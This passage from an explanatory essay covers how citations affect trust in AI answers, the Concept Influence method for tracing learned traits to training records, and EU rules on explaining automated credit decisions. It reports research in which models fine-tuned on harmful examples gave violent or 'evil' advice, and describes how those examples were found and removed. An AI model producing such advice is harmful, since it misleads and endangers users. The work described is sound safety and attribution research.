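A trace with links to its sources might make a decision look well supported even if nobody follows the links. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links affect trust in AI search results, using an experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read answers on nine subjects, including gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy they were. Adding references raised trust, even when the references were broken or invented.

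Li and Aral also tested colours that marked where the AI system was more or less certain. Participants trusted the answers less with these markings, even when the markings showed high confidence. A lender that added margins of error to its influence scores might therefore make readers doubt even the reliable scores.

Invalid references may persuade people partly because few check them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants received relevant citations, and others received random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations did not clearly raise trust more than one. Participants checked citations in only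 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (just under 10 per cent), and holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check.

Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their results are less clear. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The direct comparison with uncited answers included only answers whose random citations people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People who checked citations also gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

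Sources can also help people notice mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. According to the paper, useless sources or broken links probably wouldn't have this effect. These results are compatible with Li and Aral's, because a link can raise trust on average and still help the people who use it.

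None of these experiments gave people a trace of an agent's decision that included its prompts, documents and training data. The baker has more reason to check a source than someone testing a chatbot, but would also have much more to read. To find out whether a trace helps, researchers could plant a known mistake in some of the runs and measure how often people find it with and without the trace.

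### Grouping records and naming concepts

The simplest way to shorten a trace is to group the records by contributor or dataset. The lender could replace 1,000 scores with three, for Ana, Ben and Chen, or report one score for the loan pool and another for the base model's training data. Grouped scores are convenient for payment and help the engineer decide where to look first. But they are little help in working out what the model learned, because Ben's 300 records may cover farms, shops and bakeries.

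An engineer can also group records by what they taught the model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a general behaviour instead of the exact words of one answer. It argues that ordinary influence functions often find records that share words with an answer, even when the engineer is interested in something broader.

While a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, for example by comparing texts that express the concept with texts that don't. If a is the list of activations and v is the direction, the strength of the concept is their dot product:

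c = v · a

Concept Influence replaces the model's output in the influence function with c, which represents a concept. The resulting score estimates how much a training record strengthened or weakened that concept when the model processed a particular text.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on two models with about 7 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets, each mixing harmless examples with examples of bad medical advice, insecure code, harmful opinions or mistakes in mathematics. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest for a trait such as "evil", and retrained. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. They also ran the reverse test, training only on the highest-ranked examples. With the computer code dataset, a model trained this way scored about 10 out of 100 for "evil", as judged by another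 language model, compared with about 1 for a model trained on the full set.

The method can also report groups of records. To do this, Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, with stray remarks about identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which are much easier to connect with the violent advice.

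Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples, about as long as an ordinary influence function, which took 1,161. Neither figure includes the time needed to estimate the curvature. An approximation called Vector Filter took 57 seconds, making it more than 20 times faster. It calculates only v · a for each training example, without using gradients, so it finds records that express a concept whether or not training on them would change the model.

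This shortcut is less reliable under distribution shift, meaning here that the training examples are about something quite different from the behaviour under investigation. When the harmful examples were mistakes in mathematics and the trait was "evil", Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify them. It did very well on a set of real conversations, where the harmful examples were closer to the trait. A model trained on the 5 per cent of conversations that Vector Filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the quick methods when the training examples and the behaviour are close in subject, and the slower ones when they differ.

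For the loan adapter, an engineer could look for a direction that represents irregular income and find the records that strengthened it. The result might be "the model learned to mark down irregular incomes mainly from Ben's loans to seasonal farms", which is much closer to a reason than a list of record numbers. But the engineer has to choose the concept before searching. If the real cause was the baker's postcode, a search for irregular income would still return plausible records. The engineer should therefore start by editing the application to find out which fact the model responded to.

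A model built around named concepts would make that choice less arbitrary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one called Steerling. Like PRISM, it divides the score for each possible next word into parts, but some of its parts are named concepts. An engineer could read off how much each concept contributed to "declined" without estimating it. However, the paper does not claim to measure the causal influence of training data at the scale of trillions of tokens.

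### What European law requires

As Binns and colleagues note, US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this right means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result.

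The court said that a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. It suggested that a company might instead explain how different personal data would have led to a different result. The engineer makes this comparison, f(x′, T), by editing the application. A ranked list of other people's loans would not provide it, however accurate the scores were.

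A company also can't refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets or other people's privacy. If it believes the information is protected, it must give that information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The baker might therefore never see Ben's records, even if a judge had examined them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk. If the baker had applied through a limited company, the right might not have covered the decision.

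For an Article 86 explanation, the lender could use the run record to show that the agent recommended a refusal, which policy it applied and whether a loan officer reviewed the case. The contribution records would add very little, since the names of the people who supplied the training data aren't among the main elements of the decision.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and authorities can detect risks and monitor the system. A run record like the one described earlier could meet much of this requirement. However, Article 12 doesn't require the log to link each decision to the training data, or give the baker a right to read it.

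The EU postponed many of these rules in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include credit assessment. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 12. Article 86 is in a later chapter but depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which is in the postponed part, so it is unclear whether the baker could use Article 86 before December 2027. The GDPR right is separate and already applies.

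The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The summary describes the main datasets and sources rather than individual records, so it could help a publisher find out whether a developer had collected text from its website. The baker couldn't use it to find out whether any of that text had led the base model to associate a postcode with unpaid debts.
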